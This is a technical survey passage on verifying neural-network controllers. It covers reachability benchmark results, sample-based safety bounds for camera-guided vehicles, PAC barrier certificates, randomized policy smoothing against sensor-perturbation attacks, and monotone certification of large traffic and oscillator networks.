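Calling a controller robust does not prove that it meets its specification. The competition's double pendulum, two linked rods that the controller has to keep upright, comes with a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the less robust one. For the more robust one, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a run that violates its specification, taking between 0.4 and 5.6 seconds.

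The two controllers were tested on different specifications, so this doesn't show that the labels are the wrong way round. Both start with all angles and angular speeds between 1.0 and 1.3. The less robust controller has to keep them between $-1.7$ and 2 for one second, and the more robust one between $-1.5$ and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The upper limit is 0.7 above the highest starting value for the less robust controller and 0.2 above it for the more robust one. The less robust controller acts every 0.05 seconds and the more robust one every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues don't report testing either controller on the other's specification, which a fair comparison would need.

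## Camera-based steering and guarantees drawn from samples

The controllers discussed so far take a few numbers as input, such as a robot's position and heading. A controller that steers by camera takes an image, and even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels gives it 128 inputs. With only two brightness levels per pixel, there would be $2^{128}$ possible images, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is too many to cover with a grid. There is also no formula for the image a camera will record at a given position, because the image depends on the light, the road surface and the surroundings.

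*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) verifies camera-based controllers by combining worst-case proofs with random sampling. The controllers' tasks were to keep a simulated car in its lane, to do the same with a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, and to steer a simulated aircraft as it taxis. The 2026 version adds a simulated drone.

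### An image model and 2,000 proofs

Ma and colleagues replace the camera with an image generator, a neural network $g(s,z)$. It takes the state $s$ and ten numbers $z$ between $-1$ and 1, which stand for influences such as lighting and road texture, and outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels. For the simulated car, they trained the generator on 20,000 images labelled with the car's state. For the scale model, they adapted it with 400 hand-labelled images. In the 2025 version, they also trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the verifier has to bound the generator as well as the controller.

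Verifying one starting state then works like the reachability analysis in the competition benchmarks, except that alpha-beta-CROWN must bound the controller's actions for every image the generator can produce. The starting state counts as verified for $K$ steps if no enclosure up to step $K$ contains an unsafe state. For the two cars, a state is unsafe if the car is more than 1 metre from the centre of the lane.

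This part of the claim is worst-case and even allows the lighting to change completely between frames. Allowing for such changes is more than most drives require and makes the enclosures larger. The claim about starting states is probabilistic. Ma and colleagues treat the two differently because engineers can collect typical starting states from driving data, whereas the distribution of everything that affects an image is much harder to describe or sample.

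They drew $N = 2{,}000$ starting states independently and tried to verify each one. If $|V|$ of them pass, the probability that a new starting state is safe for $K$ steps is at least

$$\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. Ma and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05, so the second term is 0.030. The bound is therefore 0.970 if all 2,000 states pass, 0.920 if 1,900 pass and 0.470 if 1,000 pass. A safe state whose proof fails counts against the controller, so loose enclosures reduce the bound in addition to the 0.030 for sampling.

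A state that passes for $K+1$ steps also passes for $K$, so the bound cannot rise as the horizon grows. Ma and colleagues plot it against $K$ for their own controllers, which they trained to be verifiable, and for three baselines. RESPO uses reachability estimates during reinforcement learning, SAC-RCBF adds a barrier-function layer, and VSRL verifies the controller over gradually longer horizons during training. Ma and colleagues report significantly higher bounds for their own controllers than for any baseline, but they give only curves, without numerical values. VSRL could not train a controller for the drone task because it has to verify the controller over its whole input space, and the drone's images have 4,096 pixels.

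Each curve uses the same 2,000 states at every horizon without losing confidence. The states verified for a long horizon are a subset of those verified for a short one, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a single margin of 0.030 that holds for all horizons at once. Comparing several controllers is less certain, because each curve has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too high at some horizon, and the chance that at least one of four is too high can reach 20 per cent.

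### How far the image model can be trusted

The proof assumes that for every real image the generator can produce one that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$. In the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues test this by searching for the $z$ that best reproduces each image in a test set. The average error fell quickly as they increased the length of $z$ from 2 to 64 numbers. The search may miss the best match, so these errors are, if anything, too high. However, the proof needs a close match for every image, and a small average error doesn't show that. Neither version gives a value for $\epsilon$ in its main text.

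The training images also cover a narrower range than the safety claim. For the simulated car, they extend to 0.8 metres from the lane centre, while the safety limit is 1 metre. For the aircraft, they extend to 10 metres, while the limit is 12.5 metres. An enclosure can therefore contain positions for which the generator was never trained on a real image. The drone's task is to avoid an obstacle, but the safety limits Ma and colleagues list for it concern only altitude and tilt.

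*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem. It models a camera-guided system with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, then measures how well the resulting guarantee applies to the real world.

### The safety probability and the confidence level

A guarantee from samples contains two probabilities. Suppose a controller is safe from at least 95 per cent of starting states, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent is a lower bound on the chance that a newly drawn starting state is safe. The 99.9 per cent is the confidence in that bound, which can be too high if the sample happens to contain too few dangerous states. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and calculated a bound, at most about one would get a bound above the true probability.

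Suppose a verifier checks 2,000 starting states and all of them pass. If the true probability of passing is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{2000}$, which is slightly less than 0.001 when $p = 0.9965$. A controller with a lower $p$ would be even less likely to pass every check, so with 99.9 per cent confidence $p$ is at least about 0.9965. This is the exact binomial bound, which can also be calculated when some samples fail.

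Hoeffding's inequality, which Ma and colleagues use, gives a much weaker result. Its one-sided form subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)} = 0.042$ from the observed share, leaving 0.958. Their formula gives 0.956 because it limits errors in both directions and so uses $\ln(2/\delta)$. The inequality is valid for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance. For yes/no results, the variance is largest when half of the samples fail and close to zero when almost none do.

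The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ that the samples actually show. In the form that Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, it subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

With no failures, $\hat\sigma^2$ is zero and only the second term remains. The table compares the three bounds at 99.9 per cent confidence.

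| Inequality | Bound from 2,000 samples without a failure | Failure-free samples needed for 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 95.8% | 3.5 trillion |
| Empirical Bernstein | 99.1% | 17.7 million |
| Exact binomial | 99.65% | 6.9 million |

For the exact bound, the number of samples is about $\ln(1/\delta)$ divided by the permitted failure probability. Raising confidence from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent therefore only doubles the number of samples, but the same increase in the safety probability multiplies it by 1,000. A single failure among the samples would raise the requirement from 6.9 million to 9.2 million.

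At one second each, 6.9 million proofs would take 80 days on one processor. For a small system, a proof that covers every starting state can be much faster. Badings and colleagues took 42 seconds on average to certify 99.9999 per cent for a system with two state variables.

### Why the number of samples need not grow with dimension

These formulas do not include the number of state variables or pixels. Each sample gives a yes or a no, and the bound depends only on how many there are of each. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country. Each proof takes longer for a larger system, but the number of proofs stays the same.

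In return, the claim covers a share of the starting states instead of all of them. Suppose a controller fails only when every state variable lies in the lowest tenth of its range. With two variables, this region makes up 1 per cent of the volume, and 2,000 uniform samples will almost certainly include some states from it. With six variables, it makes up one millionth, and the samples will miss it 99.8 per cent of the time. The bound is still correct, because a uniformly drawn starting state is very unlikely to be in that region, but a car that always leaves from the same parking space may start there every day.

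The bound therefore applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If a change in conditions makes some states up to ten times as likely, the permitted failure probability can also rise up to tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5 per cent in the example. The guarantee does not cover states that had no chance of appearing in the sample.

### Slack that more samples cannot remove

Yu and colleagues work with model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. In their example, which has two state variables and no noise, solving the problem took 2.06 milliseconds on average. A neural network that imitates the optimiser took 0.028 milliseconds.

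They prove that the system respects its limits and reaches its target as long as the network's planned actions stay within 0.00026 of the optimiser's throughout a run. To estimate how often this holds, they simulate runs from random starting states and check the condition at every step. It held for 90,951 of 100,000 starting states. The next table gives the lower bounds at 99.999 per cent confidence. The last column gives the exact binomial bound for approximately the same success rates.

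| Samples | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.870 |
| 10,000 | 0.885 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| 100,000 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.906 |

Yu and colleagues compared two inequalities, and empirical Bernstein was the better one. The exact bound is better still, and it can be used here because each of their results is yes or no. The choice of bound matters most for small samples.

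None of the three can rise much above 0.91, because the condition holds only about that often. The controller is much safer than that. Yu and colleagues simulated 500,000 further runs, and every one reached the target without breaking a limit. Because the system has no noise and a simple backup controller keeps it at the target, one run shows whether its starting state is safe. The exact binomial bound for the 500,000 runs is 0.99998 at the same confidence. Almost all the slack therefore comes from the condition, since a network can deviate from the optimiser by more than 0.00026 and still be safe.

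Yu and colleagues wanted a bound of at least 0.90, and only the largest sample gave one. Their procedure enlarges the sample until the bound is high enough, then confirms the bound with a fresh sample. The second sample is necessary because each repeated attempt adds to the chance of error. If an engineer tests ten unsafe controllers at 99.9 per cent confidence each, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 1 per cent. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, raise a similar objection to an earlier method, which uses the same confidence parameter at several stages of its analysis without dividing it between them.

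### Barrier certificates from recorded noise

Samples can also help build a certificate for a whole region of states. Such certificates are "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately" to the remaining probability of failure.

In their 2026 work on unknown noise, Wu and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the plant's equations $f$ and has $M$ independent recordings of the disturbance $d$. They look for a function $h$ that is at most 0 outside the safe set and satisfies

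$$h(f(x,d)) \ge \gamma\,h(x)$$

for every safe state $x$ and every recorded $d$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. From a state where $h$ is positive, a recorded disturbance can only lead to another state where $h$ is positive, which must be safe. A new disturbance might break the condition, though, especially if $h$ has many adjustable coefficients and fits the recordings too closely. If $h$ is linear in its $m$ coefficients and

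$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\Big),$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The system then stays safe for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and this holds for all states with positive $h$ at once.

A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 99.9 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 4,400 recordings, and the bound after 50 steps is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61. Raising this bound to 0.99 would require about 218,000 recordings. In six variables, a polynomial of the same degree has 210 coefficients and requires about 43,000 recordings at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of recordings therefore still depends on the dimension, because a certificate for more variables usually has more coefficients.

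More recordings can also shrink the certified region, because the condition on $h$ must hold for every recording, including the rarest. Wu and colleagues warn that this may leave no state where $h$ is positive. They offer a weaker version in which the condition only has to hold on average over the recordings. Its guarantee covers a single step, and its confidence level applies to each state separately. Because a run visits many states, they could not extend this guarantee to several steps for general nonlinear systems.

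The 2025 method of Wu and colleagues uses only observed transitions from one state to the next, without known equations or known noise. Its guarantee contains three numbers: the share of states it covers, the probability that a covered state leads to a safe one, and the confidence. If a random pair of a state and a disturbance violates the certificate's condition with probability at most $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, then by Markov's inequality at most 1 per cent of states can have a chance above 1 per cent of violating it. Requiring 99 per cent for both the share of states and the probability of safety therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller than 0.01. The table shows the effect for a certificate with 15 coefficients at 99.9 per cent confidence. The second row uses a more general theory, based on the VC dimension, which also covers certificates that are not linear in their coefficients.

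| What is known | What the guarantee covers | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | All states with positive $h$ at once, 99% per step | 4,400 |
| Plant, more general certificates | Each state separately, 99% for one step | 66,000 |
| Neither plant nor noise | 99% of states, 99% for one step | 440,000 |

Without the plant's equations, we don't know how it behaves between the sampled states, so the guarantee has to exclude some states. Methods that cover every state usually require a known Lipschitz constant.

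Wu and colleagues suggest applying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs. They argue that the guarantee is then very likely to cover the current state. This is true if the states in a run are distributed like the samples, which are uniform over the safe set. But a controller that lets the car drift towards one edge of the lane could spend most of its time in the 1 per cent of states that the guarantee does not cover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the safety of every run.

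### LUCID's bounds for black-box systems

In *LUCID*, Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee safety over several steps without knowing the plant or the noise. Their tool assumes independent samples and full measurements of the state. It uses the observed transitions to estimate the average value of a barrier function after one step. The barrier is a sum of sine and cosine waves, so the search for it becomes a linear program. The safety bound is the one from the random walk, $1-(\eta + cT)$, where $c$ is the permitted rise per step.

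| System (state variables) | Steps | Certified safety probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (1) | 15 | 93.07% | 1 s |
| Barr₂, nonlinear (2) | 5 | 63.17% | 4 min 38 s |
| Barr₃, nonlinear (2) | 5 | 51.63% | 3 min 20 s |
| Overtaking car with a neural-network controller (3) | 5 | 53.66% | 94 min |

Casablanca and colleagues used 1,000 transitions for each of the two nonlinear systems. In simulation from selected starting states, the safety probability was about 95 to 100 per cent across the benchmarks.

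The linear system shows where some of the slack comes from. Its state halves at every step, with a little noise added, and must stay below 0.9 in size after starting at 0.5 or less. A direct calculation puts the true failure probability below one in a billion, so practically all of the 7 per cent that the bound permits is slack. The constant $\eta$ contributes only 0.006 of that 0.07. The rest comes from $c$, about 0.004, which the bound adds 15 times.

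LUCID also needs a grid, even though it works from samples. Its linear program has to enforce the barrier conditions at a lattice of points, and the car's three variables required $70^3 = 343{,}000$ points.

The figures also lack the second layer of a sampled guarantee, a confidence level that limits how likely the bound is to be wrong. Casablanca and colleagues say they certify safety only for the empirical distribution, meaning the behaviour estimated from the data. If the estimate is wrong, the true probability of safety could be lower than the bound. LUCID can allow for estimation errors by tightening the condition on $c$, but the loss again accumulates over the horizon. An allowance of 0.02 per step would lower the car's bound from 54 to about 44 per cent over five steps.

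## Policies smoothed with random noise against sensor attacks

Random sensor noise, a hazard in the four control tasks, can also protect a controller. If the controller adds its own noise to every reading, an attacker's small change makes little difference to what the network receives. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) derives a guarantee from this idea. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a controller.

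At step $t$, the attacker adds a vector $\epsilon_t$ to the sensor reading. The controller then adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the reading. The attacker may spread the changes over the episode in any way that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\|\epsilon_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\epsilon_T\|^2} \le B,$$

where $\|\epsilon_t\|$ is the Euclidean length of the change. The total $B$ is the attacker's budget, whereas a perturbation radius limits each reading separately. If an attacker changes each of CartPole's four readings by 0.01 at every one of 200 steps, the total is $0.01\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.28. A budget of 0.28 allows this attack, but it also allows one that saves everything for the single step where it does the most damage.

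### An attacker who watches the controller

Researchers first used smoothing to protect image classifiers, where the argument is simple. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image produces a distribution of noisy images. An attacker who changes the image by a vector of length $B$ shifts this distribution by $B$ without changing its shape. Suppose the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the original distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests, the attack does the most harm if a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change separates the right answers from the wrong ones. In that worst case, the share of right answers after the attack depends only on $p$ and $B/\sigma$.

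During an episode, the attacker can react to what the controller does. Suppose the controller steers left after the first reading, and the attacker infers that the noise in that reading was probably positive. If the attacker changes the second reading only when the controller steers left, only part of the cloud of possible reading pairs moves. The attacked cloud is then no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the argument for images fails.

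Kumar and colleagues repair it with an adaptive version of the lemma. Their proof replaces the attacker with simpler ones that do at least as much harm in the worst case:

1. Random choices don't help the attacker, because always making the most harmful of those choices is at least as good.
2. Unused budget doesn't help either, so the attacker can spend what remains in the last step.
3. In the last step, only the length of the change matters, not its direction, and that length is whatever the earlier steps left over. The proof can therefore merge the last change with the one before it. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first number of the first reading.

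The final attacker no longer reacts to anything, so the argument for images applies again. This attacker is only a device for the proof. Putting the entire perturbation into the first reading would usually be a poor way to attack a real controller.

### The bound and the choice of noise

Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed controller succeeds without an attack, estimated from simulated runs. Under any attack within the budget, the probability of success is at least

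$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33. The bound is therefore 0.91 if the budget equals $\sigma$, 0.63 if it is $2\sigma$ and 0.25 if it is $3\sigma$. For the CartPole budget of 0.28 and noise of 0.2, it is 0.82.

The same formula gives a lower bound on an average score. In CartPole, the controller gets one point for each step it survives, up to 200. Its certified score is the sum of 200 certified safety probabilities, one for each horizon.

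Raising the noise level $\sigma$ makes $B/\sigma$ smaller, so the bound falls more slowly as the budget $B$ grows. But it also gives the controller worse readings, which usually lowers $p$. The table compares two hypothetical controllers, one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time with little noise and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with more.

| Budget | $\sigma = 0.2$, $p = 0.99$ | $\sigma = 0.4$, $p = 0.90$ |
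|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The best noise level therefore depends on how strong an attack the engineer expects. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in experiments, with more noise making controllers more robust until too much reduced their scores.

Smoothing can reduce performance so much that engineers give up the guarantee. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ cut the success rate without attacks to about 65 per cent for every method tested. The paper therefore deploys the controller without the added noise. Because the certificate covers only the smoothed version, the paper uses it as a check on how smoothly the network behaves.

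### Scores in four games

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on four standard tasks, with 10,000 simulated episodes per certificate and 95 per cent confidence. They also added noise during training. The last column is their reported time per episode multiplied by 10,000.

| Task | New data per step | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 200 steps | 4 numbers | 22 to 33 minutes |
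| Mountain Car, up to 999 steps | 2 numbers | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |
| Pong, one round | image of 84 by 84 pixels | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Freeway, 250 steps | image of 84 by 84 pixels | 3.8 hours |
| Pong, full game | image of 84 by 84 pixels | 10.6 to 12.9 hours |

The certified scores appear only as curves. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed controllers' certified scores were higher than ordinary controllers' scores under a real attack. This comparison is convincing even if the attack was weak, because a stronger attack would only have lowered the ordinary controllers' scores further.

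When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed controllers, the scores stayed far above the certified ones. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Attacking these controllers is difficult partly because each acts on a single random draw of the noise, so a change that works on average may fail at the decisive moment.

Later work showed that testing with common attacks does underestimate the danger. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) introduced an attack that accounts for the added noise and compared it with a standard attack on the paper's own smoothed controllers. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

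| Game | Score without attack | Standard attack | Attack designed for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The attacks in these results were much larger than the budgets that smoothing can cover, so the results don't show that the certificates are tight. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.05 takes a budget of 4.2 for a single frame. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 42 times the noise level, and the certified probability is practically zero.

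### Tight for the worst policy, loose for others

Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound is tight by constructing a one-step game that attains it. The controller takes the good action only if the first number in its noisy reading is below a threshold. For $p = 0.99$, the threshold lies $2.33\sigma$ above the true value. An attacker with a budget of $2\sigma$ can push the reading to within $0.33\sigma$ of the threshold, which lowers the probability of success to 0.63, the lowest value the bound allows.

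So no method that uses only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ can give a better bound, but the bound can still be very loose for a particular controller. For example, a controller that ignores its sensors and always takes the same action might succeed 90 per cent of the time because the plant is random. No sensor attack can affect it, so its true probability of success is 0.90 at every budget, yet the bound at a budget of $2\sigma$ is 0.24. A controller with the same success rate that depends on one fragile threshold gets the same bound, which may be exact in that case.

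Because the method uses so little information, it also works on very large networks. It only requires running the smoothed controller many times, without propagating sets through the network or knowing the plant's equations. As with the sampled guarantees for camera-based steering, the number of inputs does not appear in the formula.

The number of inputs still matters because they share the attacker's budget. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, report gains on Freeway at budgets of up to 102 grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. With the largest budget, an attacker could change one pixel by 102 levels, every pixel of a single frame by 1.2 levels, or every pixel of all 250 frames by less than a tenth of a level.

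### Why a full game of Pong got no useful guarantee

Kumar and colleagues obtained a useful certificate for a single round of Pong but not for a full game, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. They explain that the bound must allow for a worst-case game in which one disturbance can ruin all future rewards. In Pong, however, losing a round has little effect on the next, so an attacker who needs a budget $b$ to win one round needs $b\sqrt{21}$, or about $4.6b$, to win 21 rounds the same way. The certificate can't account for this because it is based only on the distribution of total scores.

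Sampling error probably contributed too, because a small uncertainty in $p$ near 1 becomes a larger uncertainty in the certified probability under attack. If all 10,000 noisy runs succeed, the exact binomial bound gives $p = 0.9997$ at 95 per cent confidence, and the certified probability at an attack budget of $2\sigma$ is 0.92. For the full game, Kumar and colleagues used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives only $p = 0.986$ for the same 10,000 successes and lowers the certified probability to 0.58. Even a controller that won every noisy game 21–0 therefore could not have received a much better certificate at that budget.

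The same effect may explain an apparent improvement by Mu and colleagues. Their method computes a lower bound on the average score directly, by solving a convex optimisation problem over all score distributions close enough to the noisy one. They report tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues on Cartpole and Freeway, though the advantage is smaller at higher noise levels. They also argue that, in theory, their bound is always at least as tight.

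That argument can't be right if both methods start from the exact distribution of noisy scores. The one-step game can be extended to produce any such distribution, with the score falling steadily as the first reading rises. The average score under attack in that game equals Kumar and colleagues' bound, so no valid method that uses only this distribution can certify a higher average. Any real gain must come from handling sampling errors or score thresholds better. The optimisation has other uses, such as bounding the effect of an attacker who changes a limited number of the controller's actions.

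### Certifying individual decisions

A tighter bound for a particular controller needs more information than its scores. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify decisions one at a time, with a separate limit on the attacker at each step. The controllers they study estimate a future score for each possible action and pick the highest. Their method averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the reading. An attack cannot change the decision if its length is below

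$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The rescaling can certify much less robustness than is available. If the estimates can range from 0 to 100 and the two averages are 60 and 50, the radius is only $0.13\sigma$. Sun and colleagues instead count how often each action comes first among the noisy copies. If the best action comes first 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, the radius is $1.64\sigma$. For a controller that always takes the same action, the radius would be limited only by sampling error.

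If an attack can change some decisions, CROP searches the possible action sequences for the lowest total score. This can give tighter bounds than treating the episode as a whole, but the number of sequences may grow exponentially. With 20 uncertain decisions between two actions, there can be about a million. The controller also must evaluate many noisy copies of the observation at every step, whereas policy smoothing needs only one.

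CROP also includes a simpler bound for whole episodes, based on a Lipschitz constant. It subtracts about $0.8\,B/\sigma$ from the probability of success $p$, where $B$ is the attack budget. With $p = 0.99$ and $B = \sigma$, this leaves 0.19, compared with 0.91 from the formula by Kumar and colleagues. Wu and colleagues themselves call this approach loose. Mu and colleagues say that CROP doesn't cover attackers who adapt during an episode.

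### Training controllers to work with noise

The episode bound depends only on scores under noise, so better training can raise it only by improving those scores. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed controllers lost much of their normal performance and gained little robustness. For controllers with a fixed list of actions, they added a denoiser, a network that reconstructs the original reading before the controller uses it. With the denoiser, their Pong controller scored 20.4 out of 21 without an attack.

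CAMP, the method by Wang and colleagues, trains the controller with a penalty so that it rates its best action above the others by a wider margin. Applying the penalty directly made the controller overestimate future scores, so a second network learns the task without the penalty and the controller imitates that network. In the five-frame version of Cartpole, CAMP doubled the certified score at noise level $\sigma = 0.4$ for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Gains in the image-based games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most tasks, such as 29.75 hours instead of 14.60 on a GPU for Freeway.

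Wang and colleagues also attacked their controllers and measured scores above the certified ones. They attribute the gap to the certificate covering the worst possible case and to their attacks using their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. The attack by Kumar and colleagues saves its budget by acting only when it can make the controller choose a much worse action.

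Another approach is to train for consistency. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the average of the total reward $R$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R].$$

A negative $\beta$ penalizes a controller for variable results. This penalty generally raised the certified scores in a lunar-landing task, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average.

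The formula for the bound suggests why, since at large attack budgets it favours scores that a controller almost always reaches. Suppose one controller scores 100 points in 90 per cent of noisy runs and 0 in the rest, while another scores 80 in 99.9 per cent and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 90 against about 80, but at a budget of $2\sigma$ its certified average is 24, while the second's is 69.

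More caution raised the certified scores only up to a point. In the lunar-landing task, they rose as $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ and fell at $-0.8$. In the maintenance problem, moderately cautious controllers repaired the machine earlier, so a misreading was less likely to change the decision. Very cautious controllers spent too much on repairs.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first reading. For Euclidean budgets, the adaptive lemma shows that attacks on later readings can't lower the worst-case bound. The same is true for budgets that add up the absolute changes, the other kind they tested. Their theory also allows budgets that give less weight to many small changes than the Euclidean length does. Under those budgets, an attacker can gain by spreading changes over many steps, but the assumption excludes such attacks.

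## Networks with thousands of state variables

The proofs about plants so far covered at most about a dozen state variables, the size of the largest reachability benchmarks. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables in nine minutes and an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables in thirteen minutes, both on a laptop. Their method needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any chosen state and input, not the plant's equations. It works because these systems are monotone, meaning they preserve order.

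### Traffic on two roads

Suppose cars enter one road at a fixed rate, move on to a second road and then leave. The state consists of the two traffic densities $q_1$ and $q_2$, each between 0 and 50. At each step they become

$$q_1' = q_1 + 0.5\,(8.3 - F), \qquad q_2' = q_2 + 0.5\,\big(F - \varphi(q_2)\big), \qquad F = \min\big(\varphi(q_1),\, \sigma(q_2)\big).$$

Here $\varphi(q) = 10(1-e^{-0.1q})$ is the flow of cars ready to leave a road, and $\sigma(q) = 10(1-(q/50)^3)$ is the flow the next road can accept. Both densities start at 10 or less and must never exceed 40.

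Adding cars to either road never reduces the number of cars on any road at the next step. A fuller first road releases more cars, but the increase is never larger than the number of cars added, and a fuller second road holds cars back on the first. More generally, a system with next state $f(x,u)$ is monotone if $x \le y$ and $u \le v$ always imply $f(x,u) \le f(y,v)$, where $\le$ means that every variable on the left is at most as large as the same variable on the right.

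The run from (10, 10), the highest permitted start, therefore always stays at or above every other run. If it never exceeds 40 on either road, no other run does. Checking this one run is enough, but the run never ends, so a proof still needs a certificate.

The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. The unsafe set for congestion has this property, but the one for balancing a pole on a cart doesn't, because the pole can fall to either side.

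### Checks at the corners of boxes

Alavi and colleagues use a certificate $B$ that is itself monotone, so it never falls when a variable rises. They cover the state space with boxes and choose three thresholds $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$. The one-step version has three conditions:

- $B \le \gamma$ at the upper corner of every box that covers starting states.
- $B \ge \eta$ at the lower corner of every box that covers unsafe states.
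- For every box, if $B \le \delta$ at the lower corner, then $B \le \delta$ at the state that follows the upper corner.

Any state $x$ in a box lies between its lower and upper corners. If $B(x) \le \delta$, then $B \le \delta$ also holds at the lower corner, so the third condition applies, and the next state from $x$ is at or below the next state from the upper corner. Checking these two corners therefore covers the whole box, without the Lipschitz margin that UniQQ needed between grid points.

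The slack comes from the third condition, which treats every state in the box as if it were at the upper corner. If one box covers the whole safe region, its upper corner is (40, 40). The second road is then too full to take enough cars, and the next state is (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe.

A certificate checked $K$ steps ahead can avoid this problem. If $B \le \delta$ at the first $K$ states of the run from the lower corner, the certificate requires $B \le \delta$ only at the state $K$ steps after the upper corner. From (40, 40), the density on the first road rises to about 46 and drops back below 40 after about 35 steps. Alavi and colleagues certified the two roads in 0.05 seconds with $K = 100$, splitting the state space into four boxes. Their algorithm needed 103,000 boxes when $K = 1$.

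They conclude that looking further ahead greatly reduces the number of boxes. Choosing the boxes better also greatly reduces it. By direct calculation, the state after (25, 25) is (24.8, 24.8), so no run can leave the box where both densities are at most 25. A partition that includes this box needs only six boxes for a one-step certificate. The figure of 103,000 is so much higher because the automatic splitting cuts boxes across their longest side and doesn't search for one that the system cannot leave.

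### Every safe monotone system has a monotone certificate

Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe under all permitted inputs exactly when a monotone certificate exists. One direction is the usual barrier argument. For the other, take all states that the system can reach, add every state below one of them, and let $B$ be low on this set and high everywhere else. This $B$ has the required properties:

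- It is monotone, because the set contains everything below each of its members.
- No step leaves the set. If $x$ lies below a reachable state $y$, then the state after $x$ lies below the state after $y$, which is also reachable.
- The set contains no unsafe state. If an unsafe state lay below a reachable one, the reachable state would be unsafe too.

They prove a similar result for systems where a controller chooses the input.

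Searching only for monotone certificates does not loosen the bound here, because every safe system that has a certificate also has a monotone one. This is unusual for a restriction on a certificate's shape. The restriction to polynomial barriers, for example, did loosen the bound.

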